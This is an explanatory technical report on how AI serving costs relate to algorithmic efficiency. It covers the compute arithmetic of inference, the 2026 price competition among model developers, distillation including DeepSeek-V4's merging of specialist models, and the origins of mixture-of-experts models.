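# Pressure to cut AI serving costs as a source of algorithmic efficiency gains

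## What does serving a model cost, and how could that cost shape research?

Serving cost covers the chips, power and time needed to produce a given amount of output from a trained AI model. A company that sells access to its models incurs this cost with every request, so it has a constant incentive to find methods that do the same work with less computation. Several well-known techniques reduce serving cost. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of the network for each word, and quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Engineers have also found forms of attention (the operation that relates each word to the ones before it) that need less computation, and faster ways to generate output. All of these raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of performance takes less computation on the same hardware.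 Whether pressure to cut serving costs led to these techniques is a separate question, as is whether they made the most capable models, known as the frontier, any more capable.

### Training and serving

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. During training, the network predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained network to produce output, and engineers call it serving when the output goes to users.

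*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a count of operations that can be used to estimate the compute for both training and serving a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run over D tokens, while serving needs only the forward pass, at 2N per token. The count leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which was small for the 1,024-token passages used in the paper but is not small when a user pastes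 in a whole book.

Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and serving it takes about 10¹¹ operations per token. Serving has therefore used as much arithmetic as training after 30 trillion tokens, three times the number in the training data. The same ratio holds for models in general, and busy services reach it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, says cumulative inference costs are comparable to the initial cost of training and sometimes exceed it. Serving also costs more than the operation count suggests, because a chip generating text spends most of its time on something other than arithmetic.

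### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. It fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to every token, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip has to fetch every weight again for each new token, and it does only one or two operations per byte fetched, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip, implies that the chip could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second against 3.35 TB a second of memory traffic). With a single user, well over 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is therefore idle during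 decode.

The weights are not the only traffic. Attention works with two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token so far. The chip keeps them in a store called the KV cache so that it need not compute them afresh, and it reads that store too for every new token. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, give a lower bound on the time per token that brings these quantities together. For a batch of B users it comes to:

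time per pass ≥ the larger of (W + K) / M and 2NB / F

Here W is the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of the KV cache for the whole batch, M the memory traffic the chip can sustain per second, and F the operations it can do per second. The left-hand term usually sets the limit during decode. But *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, shows that decode can be limited by arithmetic when batches are very large, and prefill by memory traffic when prompts are very short.

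### A worked example

At 8 bits per parameter, the 50-billion-parameter model takes up 50 GB. An H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so one pass over the weights takes about 15 milliseconds, which limits a single user to at most about 67 tokens a second. (Ali and colleagues calculate 21 milliseconds and 48 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model.) With batching, 64 users can share the chip. It reads each weight once for all of them and generates about 4,300 tokens a second in total. The extra arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds and can run during the 15 milliseconds of memory reads. Batching is the main reason serving a large model is affordable.

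For this model and chip, larger batches stop lowering the cost per token at about 295 users. Erdil derives this limit by setting the two terms of the bound equal. Beyond it, adding users only makes each one wait longer. The table uses Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100 and ignores the KV cache.

| Users in the batch | Tokens a second, each user | Tokens a second, all users | Chip rent per million tokens |
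|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 | $8.30 |
| 64 | 67 | 4,300 | $0.13 |
| 295 | 67 | 19,800 | $0.03 |
| 590 | 34 | 19,800 | $0.03 |

Ignoring the KV cache makes the larger batches look better than they are. Users share the weights, but as Ho, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), each conversation needs its own cache, and the chip must read every cache at every step. Ali and colleagues put the cache of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at about 160 kB per token. At that rate, the 30 GB that our model leaves free on an 80 GB chip would hold fewer than 3,000 tokens each for 64 users, or about 600 each for 295. Filling the memory also slows each pass to 24 milliseconds, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work. The 64 users would then get a combined 2,700 or so tokens a second instead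 of 4,300. Ho and colleagues estimate that with a million tokens of context and large batches, reading the cache takes over 94% of a decode step for current models with full attention.

The bound also shows where a researcher can save. Hardware alone can help. A B200, the H100's successor, reads about 8 TB a second and would cut the 15 milliseconds to about 6 with no change to the model. Algorithmic savings come from reading fewer bytes per token. Distillation yields a model with fewer parameters, mixture-of-experts leaves most parameters unread for a given token, and quantization stores each one in fewer bytes. More efficient attention shrinks the cache or reads less of it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which yields more than one token per pass. Gschwind argues in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, an article for software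 practitioners, that architects now weigh inference cost before they build a model, and he cites mixture-of-experts and two compact forms of attention as results. If he is right, serving cost shapes a model's design before training, and so also the research that leads to that design. But he offers these examples as illustrations and does not trace their origins.

### The competition over cost in 2026

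Pressure to cut serving costs is easy to document, at least for the present. Early in 2026, many firms urged their staff to use AI as much as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing", and then received large bills. The bills came as a shock partly because Anthropic and others had moved business customers from flat subscriptions to charges by use. The head of a French startup told Bloomberg that one chief executive had shown him an invoice for millions of dollars for a single month of AI use. *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models* (2026), a July Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times, covered three model releases within about a week, all marketed partly on cost. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 completes more work with significantly fewer tokens. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, described Grok 4.5 as twice as token-efficient as comparable models, and Mark Zuckerberg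 promised "attractive" prices for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

By October the price competition had spread. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% soon after launch. It also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Among some 120,000 companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, though OpenRouter's users are mostly startups. Cost was only part of the reason, as some customers disliked the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model or its rule on keeping data for 30 days. But the head of one software firm said he switched because his revenue rises as models get cheaper. Anthropic, which had led on capability,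 began releasing its Claude 5.5 models in late September and advertised lower cost and better efficiency.

Google also cut its entry-level consumer subscription in June, from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, as PYMNTS reported in *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites data from Ramp, an expense-management company, showing that business spending on AI is slowing while token use keeps growing. Ramp's economist attributes this mostly to competition among the frontier developers. Developers today therefore have a strong reason to reduce the cost of each token, but this is little evidence of what motivated the inventors of techniques that predate the price war by years.

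### Price and cost

Those reports are all about prices, which can fall even when costs do not. A developer can accept a lower margin or subsidize one business from another, as Meta could with its advertising income. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that some rivals' pricing has "very high margins". If he is right, those rivals could cut prices deeply without any technical advance. But he competes with them, and outsiders cannot check the accounts.

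Price tracks cost best where many companies serve the same model. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and sell access to them. In 2024 the fastest host on standard chips charged about 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and 20 cents for the 8-billion-parameter version, which Erdil estimated was less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Developers that keep their weights private don't face this competition, and their prices can be a poor guide to cost. Morales (2026) reports in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that the usage a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows could cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's per-token rates, so at most one of those prices can be close to the cost of serving such a heavy user.

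A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Researchers from three American universities and Microsoft ran models through more than 6,800 tasks, and in 32% of cases the model with the lower price per token produced the higher bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*. In one such case, Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed, while the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for $1. The claims that OpenAI and SpaceXAI made in July are about tokens per task, which a developer can reduce without changing the cost of a token. A falling price is therefore weak evidence of algorithmic progress until someone separates out the effects of margins, hardware and the number of tokens used.

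### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling training costs. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training computation, and let that function rise over time as chips and algorithms improve. The access effect is that it takes less money to reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which put it within reach of nearly anyone. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders can reach capabilities nobody had before.

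In their model, both effects come from the same shift of the curve, which helps the small laboratory catch up with last year's best model and the large one move past it, provided both can use the improvement. The leader gains less where performance nears a ceiling. For example, a program that already reads handwritten digits almost perfectly can barely improve, so cheaper training mainly helps the followers.

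Pilz and colleagues define both effects for training, though, and cheaper serving directly produces only the access effect. If the cost of running a finished model halves, more people can use it, but it is no more capable. Cheaper serving can advance the frontier only indirectly. The same technique might also make training cheaper, or the developer might spend the saving on a larger model or on letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Training may also involve serving. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, and Gschwind notes that this stage depends on efficient inference. These routes are plausible, but some techniques may not have advanced the frontier through any of them.

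### Three tests

Pressure to cut serving costs deserves credit for more capable frontier models only if the answers to three questions about a given technique are all yes.

- Was serving cost the motive? The best evidence is what the inventors wrote at the time and what they chose to measure. A paper that reports tokens per second on a live product points one way, and a paper that reports training error for a fixed computing budget points the other.
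- Do developers use the technique to train or run the strongest models? If it appears only in the small, cheap models of a product line, its effect is on access. Commercial secrecy makes this hard to settle for closed models, so much of the evidence has to come from developers who publish their weights and methods.
- Would it have come anyway? Training budgets also reward efficiency. So do phones with little memory and university groups with few chips. If one of these would have produced the same technique a year later, commercial serving deserves credit for the year.

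A technique can easily pass one test and fail another. One devised to make training cheaper may end up in every frontier model, improving the frontier even though serving cost had little to do with it. Engineers may also cut a serving bill with a technique that only budget models ever use. The last question is the hardest, because nobody can observe an AI industry without customers, and any answer can only be a matter of degree.

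## Does distillation advance the strongest models or only copy them cheaply?

The inventors of distillation wrote at the time that they wanted models cheap enough to serve to large numbers of users. It is less clear whether distillation has made the strongest models stronger, because one model (the student) normally learns by imitating another that already exists (the teacher). More recently, however, several developers have used distillation to build their own best models by training a number of specialists and combining them in one network.

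### From ensembles to a single model

Training several models on the same data and averaging their predictions is a simple way to improve almost any machine-learning system. Such an ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than its individual models, but running ten models costs ten times as much as running one. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed that a single small model could learn to reproduce the predictions of a large ensemble.

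Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, developed the idea further and called it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They explain that an ensemble may need too much computation to deploy to many users, and that serving has much stricter limits on delay and computing power than training. They tested the method on a slightly outdated version of the speech model behind Android's voice search. Ten copies, each trained from a different random start, together classified 61.1% of short slices of audio correctly, against 58.9% for one copy. A single student of the same size as one copy, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8%. It kept over 80% of the improvement at about a tenth of the ensemble's serving cost. Google could therefore offer a better product on the same serving budget, although the ensemble had already reached higher accuracy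 than the student.

Jeff Dean, now Google's chief AI scientist, described the origin of distillation in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He recalled that the team had about 300 million images and trained separate models on subsets such as mammals or indoor scenes. Some 50 of these specialists together worked much better than one general model, he said, but they were "not a very practical thing to serve". Distillation was meant to turn them into something Google could run. The 2015 paper instead reports 61 specialists, 100 million images and a rise in accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. It also says that the team had not yet managed to distil the specialists back into one large network. Dean may have been remembering other experiments as well, but in both accounts the problem to solve was serving.

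### What the softer numbers teach

A classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of answer i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it spreads the probabilities more evenly. Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and considers three answers:

| | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
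| Teacher's score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The correct label for an image of a 2 marks 3 and 7 as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show the student that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. A confident teacher may give the wrong answers probabilities of a millionth or a billionth, which have almost no influence on training at temperature 1. A higher temperature makes these probabilities large enough to affect training.

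Training moves each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. An untrained student gives each answer a probability of 0.33. If the target is the plain label, training lowers the scores for "3" and "7" equally, because the gap is 0.33 for both. If the target is the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2, the gap is 0.24 for "7" but only 0.09 for "3". The student then learns from one picture both the correct digit and something about which digits look similar.

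Hinton and colleagues got the best results from a weighted average of both kinds of target:

loss = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q₁)

H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the second set of probabilities predicts the first. Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the correct label, and q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The weight λ on the label is usually small. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. When T is very high, the first term amounts to matching the teacher's scores directly, as Buciluă and his co-authors had done. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

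The soft targets carry a surprising amount of information. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it learned from labels and 74 when it learned from a larger network, which made 67. Another student never saw a 3 in training, yet recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test after the team corrected its bias against that answer. With only 3% of its training data, the speech model reached 44.5% accuracy using ordinary labels and 57.0% using soft targets, close to the 58.9% it achieved with all the data.

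The same loss works for language models, because choosing the next token is also a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the possible answers.

### The case for copying

Distillation requires someone to build the teacher model first. Dean said that Google needs the frontier model in order to distil it into a smaller one, and that distillation gets the small model very close to the performance of the largest. He also said that for several generations of Gemini, Google's family of models, each new small Flash model had been as good as the previous generation's larger Pro, or substantially better.

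This is a company's claim about its own products, and Dean named no tests. Even if it is true, distillation may not be the only reason, since a new generation also has better data and a better design. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, got a similar result before the distillation stage of training. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the base version of V4-Flash beat the earlier V3.2 on most benchmarks while using 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. DeepSeek credits architecture, data and training methods. Whatever the cause, a Flash model that matches last year's Pro mainly gives more people access to a level of capability that already existed.

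Competitors can use distillation too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes matching the teacher's probabilities, which requires access to them, from training on text that the teacher has written. The second method works even when a rival can reach the teacher only through its public interface. DeepSeek used this method to train other companies' small models on the written reasoning of its own R1. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu at the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives scores for two of these students on AIME 2024, a set of hard school-competition mathematics problems. After training on 800,000 of R1's answers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored 55.5% with 7 billion parameters and 69.7% with 14 billion. DeepSeek did this openly with its own teacher, but a developer could use the same procedure with answers collected from a competitor's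 model.

Imitation has limits. Lu cites a 2023 study which found that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the newer method described below succeeds only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has capabilities that are new to the student. A higher score alone is not enough. A student that meets both conditions can close much of the gap, but it needs improvements of its own to surpass the strongest models.

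### Grading the student's own work

The case that distillation improves performance rests largely on changing which model writes the training text. In ordinary distillation of a language model, the student learns to imitate text written by the teacher. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no training in how to continue, and its errors accumulate over a long answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose. Training makes the student less likely to choose tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability.

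Reinforcement learning also lets the model learn from its own attempts, but it usually gives one score for a whole attempt. A student that gets a mathematics problem wrong learns that the attempt failed but not which step was wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, which the teacher can provide in a single pass over the finished text. According to Lu, the information gained from an attempt is proportional to its length in tokens under distillation but does not grow with length under reinforcement learning.

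Thinking Machines reports three comparisons that bear on cost:

- In figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, a small model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.6% for 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% for 1,800.
- Lu's own student, with 8 billion parameters, started at 60% after training on 400,000 of a teacher's answers. On-policy distillation took it to 70% in about 150 steps. He estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million answers and 9 to 30 times the computation, but this relies on extending a trend well beyond the data.
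- In the third experiment Lu trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps. The copy recovered the teacher's score in fewer than 10, for an estimated fiftieth to hundredth of the computation.

All three leave out the computation used to produce the teacher. This omission matters most in the third experiment, where the teacher's skill came entirely from the reinforcement learning that distillation appears to beat. Lu explains that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a strategy that works, whereas distillation only has to teach that strategy. On this view, distillation reduces the computation needed to copy a skill to another model, but not the computation needed to develop the skill in the first place. Thinking Machines sells the training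 service on which Lu ran the experiments, so it has an interest in a method that works well there.

Distillation that only copies an existing model is still useful to a frontier developer, because training a model on something new often damages its earlier abilities and distillation can restore some of what was lost. Lu trained an assistant on his company's internal documents, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the earlier version of the same model raised the score to 83%, and the assistant kept its knowledge of the documents.

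### How DeepSeek-V4 merges its specialists

The same damage occurs on a larger scale when a developer wants one model to be good at mathematics, programming, search and conversation. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on all such tasks together in a mixed reinforcement learning stage. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The procedure has five steps.

1. DeepSeek trains a base model on general text, about 33 trillion tokens in the case of V4-Pro. This model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.
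2. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or following instructions, it takes a copy of the base model and trains it on good examples.
3. Each copy then goes through reinforcement learning in its own domain, where a program or another model scores its attempts. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.
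4. A single student writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains. The specialist for each prompt reads the student's answer and gives its probabilities for every possible token at every position.
5. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to those of the specialist by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them.

At one position, with q(v) as the student's probability for token v and p(v) as the specialist's, the reverse KL divergence is

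D(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

The total loss is a weighted sum of these divergences over all the specialists. Each divergence is zero when the student and specialist agree exactly. Because each term in a divergence is multiplied by the student's own probability, the loss penalizes the student heavily for doing what the specialist would avoid, and very little for leaving out one of several things the specialist might do. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.01, that token adds about 1.96 to the divergence. With the numbers reversed, it changes the divergence by only −0.04. The student therefore tends to settle on one good way of solving a problem.

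DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists in this way. One version of the method takes less compute because it uses only the probability of the token the student chose, but DeepSeek found that this made training unstable, so it compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To make this practical, it keeps the specialists in shared storage and loads each one when needed. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each.

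The approach spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 alongside DeepSeek-V4 as models whose developers have adopted it. Hugging Face notes that the teachers in these projects are usually the same size as the student, so merging does not compress anything. It does save a developer from running a dozen specialists side by side, which was Dean's problem with his image models. It also combines specialists into a single language model, a step the 2015 team had not yet taken with its own specialists. But developers now say they merge mainly because skills learned in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next.

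These models all have published weights, so they are not evidence of what the leading closed developers do. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Specialist merging clearly contributes to the strongest open models, but its role in the best closed models is unknown.

### Is merging better than mixed reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek says its method avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company that makes the MiMo models, tested this in *MOPD*. They trained three specialists from one 30-billion-parameter model, for mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, and compared several ways of combining them. On their scale, 0 is the student's score before merging and 1 is the specialists' score.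 On-policy distillation reached 0.937, mixed reinforcement learning 0.882, ordinary distillation on the specialists' answers 0.824, and training on the domains one after another 0.775.

Distillation also needed fewer samples. It matched the specialists in two domains after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while mixed reinforcement learning took 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. But the specialists had first needed their own reinforcement learning. Mixed reinforcement learning also scored slightly higher on one of the two mathematics tests, 52.7% to 51.5%, so distillation's overall lead of 0.055 does not hold on every test.

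In a later comparison, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Duke University found no such lead for on-policy distillation. They suspected that earlier studies had tested the competing methods unfairly, so they tuned each method separately on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For ordinary distillation, they trained only on the specialist's successful answers. The choice of learning rate alone changed the result of ordinary distillation by up to 11.3 percentage points. Once tuned, it was about as accurate as on-policy distillation, which used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours. When the team revisited four published comparisons, the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank in every one.

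Mixed reinforcement learning also did well in their tests. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it recovered 102.3% of the specialists' gains in one set of tasks and 100.3% in the other, leaving no shortfall for merging to make up. These percentages vary by a few points between runs, so they are best read as a tie with the specialists. Even the simplest alternative, merging the specialists' parameters without further training, can be competitive. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), it gave an average score of 31.48, compared with 31.53 for 200 steps of on-policy distillation from an ordinary starting point. Doing both gave 32.22.

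The studies differ in scale, and interference between skills could be worse in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and a dozen domains than in Xie's small ones. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at the size of DeepSeek-V4 to settle this. Ma and colleagues applied their method to the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, but they compared the result with its specialists, not with a model trained with mixed reinforcement learning. For now, the strongest argument for merging is organisational. Teams can train specialists in parallel, each with its own settings, and a failed run in one domain does not delay the others. This could well bring a better model out sooner, but ordinary distillation and parameter merging offer the same benefit.

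### Students that beat their teachers

If a student could only approach its teachers, distillation would never produce a new capability by itself. Students have in fact exceeded them, though mostly by small margins. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the merged model with its best teacher on twelve tests, and the student is ahead on eight. For five of the twelve, however, the "best teacher" was simply the student before merging. The other seven allow a comparison with a separately trained teacher:

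| Test | Before merging | Best teacher | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT Feb. 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

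The student scores higher on five of these, by at most 1.8 points, and 6.3 points lower on web research. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 0.2-point lead there is not meaningful. By default, Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward to the teachers' feedback, and that reward could account for some of the gains. The table does show that one model can nearly match most of its specialists at once, which none of the specialists had to do.

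Some newer methods aim to make the student better than its teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) pushes the student further in the direction of its teachers' training. Its merged 4-billion-parameter student consistently beat all its domain teachers on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks, while standard on-policy distillation did not. In *Train4Merge* (2026), a merged student achieved 138% of its teachers' gains, averaged over agent tasks, reasoning and perception.

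*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter student that averaged 76.1% on six benchmarks, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. This is less surprising than the sizes suggest, because the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the student. A student trained with plain on-policy distillation again scored below the teacher. An early lead may also not last. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) found that students can rise well above their teacher during training, then fall back as the teacher's guidance gradually undoes choices that were working.

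There may be a firmer limit on what the student can learn. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared how many problems small students could solve at least once in many attempts before on-policy distillation with how many they solved in a single attempt afterwards. The second figure was lower in all 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark. Distillation hardly changed the share of problems the students could solve in many attempts, but it made them more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. That reliability is valuable in practice, especially in long tasks where one mistake can ruin the outcome, but it differs from being able to solve new problems. The finding comes from small models and might not hold for large ones.

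Developers can get past both ceilings by alternating distillation with reinforcement learning. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) argues that teachers limit what distillation can teach, while a reward for correct answers does not depend on a teacher, so its recipe adds a round of mixed reinforcement learning after the merge. Xiaomi proposes a longer cycle in which the merged model goes back into specialist training to produce better teachers for the next student, and Ma and colleagues report gains from repeating the process. In such a cycle, new capabilities come from reinforcement learning, and distillation combines most of what the specialists learned into a single starting model for the next round. This saves training computation even if the resulting model is never served.

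## Was mixture-of-experts built for cheaper serving or for better training?

Researchers at Google developed the modern mixture-of-experts layer to train networks with far more parameters than they could otherwise afford. The design also made serving cheaper, because a model that uses few of its parameters for each token does less arithmetic in both training and serving. But the provider still has to keep every parameter in memory, and gets the full saving only when many people use the model at once.

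### More parameters for the same computation

Combining several expert networks under a gating network dates from 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a layer that fits inside a larger model and runs only a few of its experts for each input. Their starting point was that the number of parameters limits how much information a network can absorb, so bigger training sets call for bigger networks. Because parameters and examples then both increase, the compute needed to train a dense model rises roughly with the square of the scale, and hardware was not improving fast enough to keep up. Hinton and Dean, who had proposed distillation two years earlier to make ensembles cheap to serve, were co-authors, but the introduction discusses the cost of training and does not mention serving users.

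In their first experiments, Shazeer and colleagues trained models on 829 million words of news, raising the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping to about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower for the largest model. One of their models beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation. With 100 billion words of training text, quality improved as models grew to 68 billion parameters but got worse at 137 billion, possibly because the model had become too sparse.

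### The router and its experts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single network in a feed-forward layer with many, the experts, and adds a small router that assigns tokens to them. The layer handles a token in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's representation x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. This gives a score hᵢ for each expert.
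2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest, a rule known as top-k selection.
3. It converts the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Only the k chosen experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those weights.

The gating equation puts steps 2 to 4 together:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and both sums run over only the top k experts. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the model doesn't run the other two. Because the weights multiply the experts' outputs, ordinary training can adjust the router along with the rest of the model.

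Without further measures, the router soon sends most tokens to the same few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster and attract even more tokens. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with no correction, its busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8 instead of about 35.6. They therefore added a penalty for uneven use. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give a simpler version:

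balancing loss = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. If four experts are used evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the loss equals α. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss equals 4α. The paper sets α to 0.01, which is small enough to keep the penalty from interfering with the main task of predicting text.

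Engineers can also cap the number of tokens an expert accepts. With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a 25% margin, each expert has room for 125, and any further tokens skip the layer. DeepSeek's models rely mostly on another method. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's work, reports that each expert has a bias, which the model adds to that expert's score when choosing where to send a token. Training raises the bias of idle experts and lowers that of busy ones, so the main loss needs little or no penalty for imbalance.

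### Training savings at Google, 2020 to 2021

Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, put mixture-of-experts layers into a transformer that translated 100 languages into English. They complained that researchers often overlooked training efficiency, and they reported their own compute use in detail. Their largest mixture-of-experts model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 Google TPU cores, using 22 core-years. Their best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks and 235.5 core-years and translated less well. The 600-billion-parameter model was 16 times the size of their 37.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model but took only 3.6 times as many core-years to train.

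In 2017 Shazeer had thought that a router needed to compare at least two experts per token to learn. Fedus and colleagues showed with their Switch models that one was enough, which made the layer simpler and reduced traffic between chips. They aimed to maximise the number of parameters while holding the arithmetic per token constant. They claimed that their models trained up to seven times faster than T5-Base, a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token, and four times faster than the much larger T5-XXL. The gain depends on the dense model chosen for comparison. In one test on the same chips, T5-Large took 131 hours to reach a set level of quality and a Switch model took 63, about half as long.

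Google's GLaM applied mixture-of-experts to a general language model like OpenAI's GPT-3. It had 1.2 trillion parameters and used 96.6 billion of them per token. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *GLaM* that it outscored GPT-3 on average over 29 tests, while using a third of the energy to train and half the arithmetic per token to run. They credit the energy saving partly to newer chips and software, and a rough count suggests these account for nearly all of it. GLaM does about half as many operations per token as GPT-3 but trained on 600 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, so both training runs took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

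A better comparison is with an earlier point in the same run, after 280 billion tokens, when GLaM matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's scores with about half the arithmetic and a sixth of the energy. A factor of two is therefore a closer estimate of what sparsity saved, though some of that saving may be due to the data, which Du and colleagues had filtered carefully for quality.

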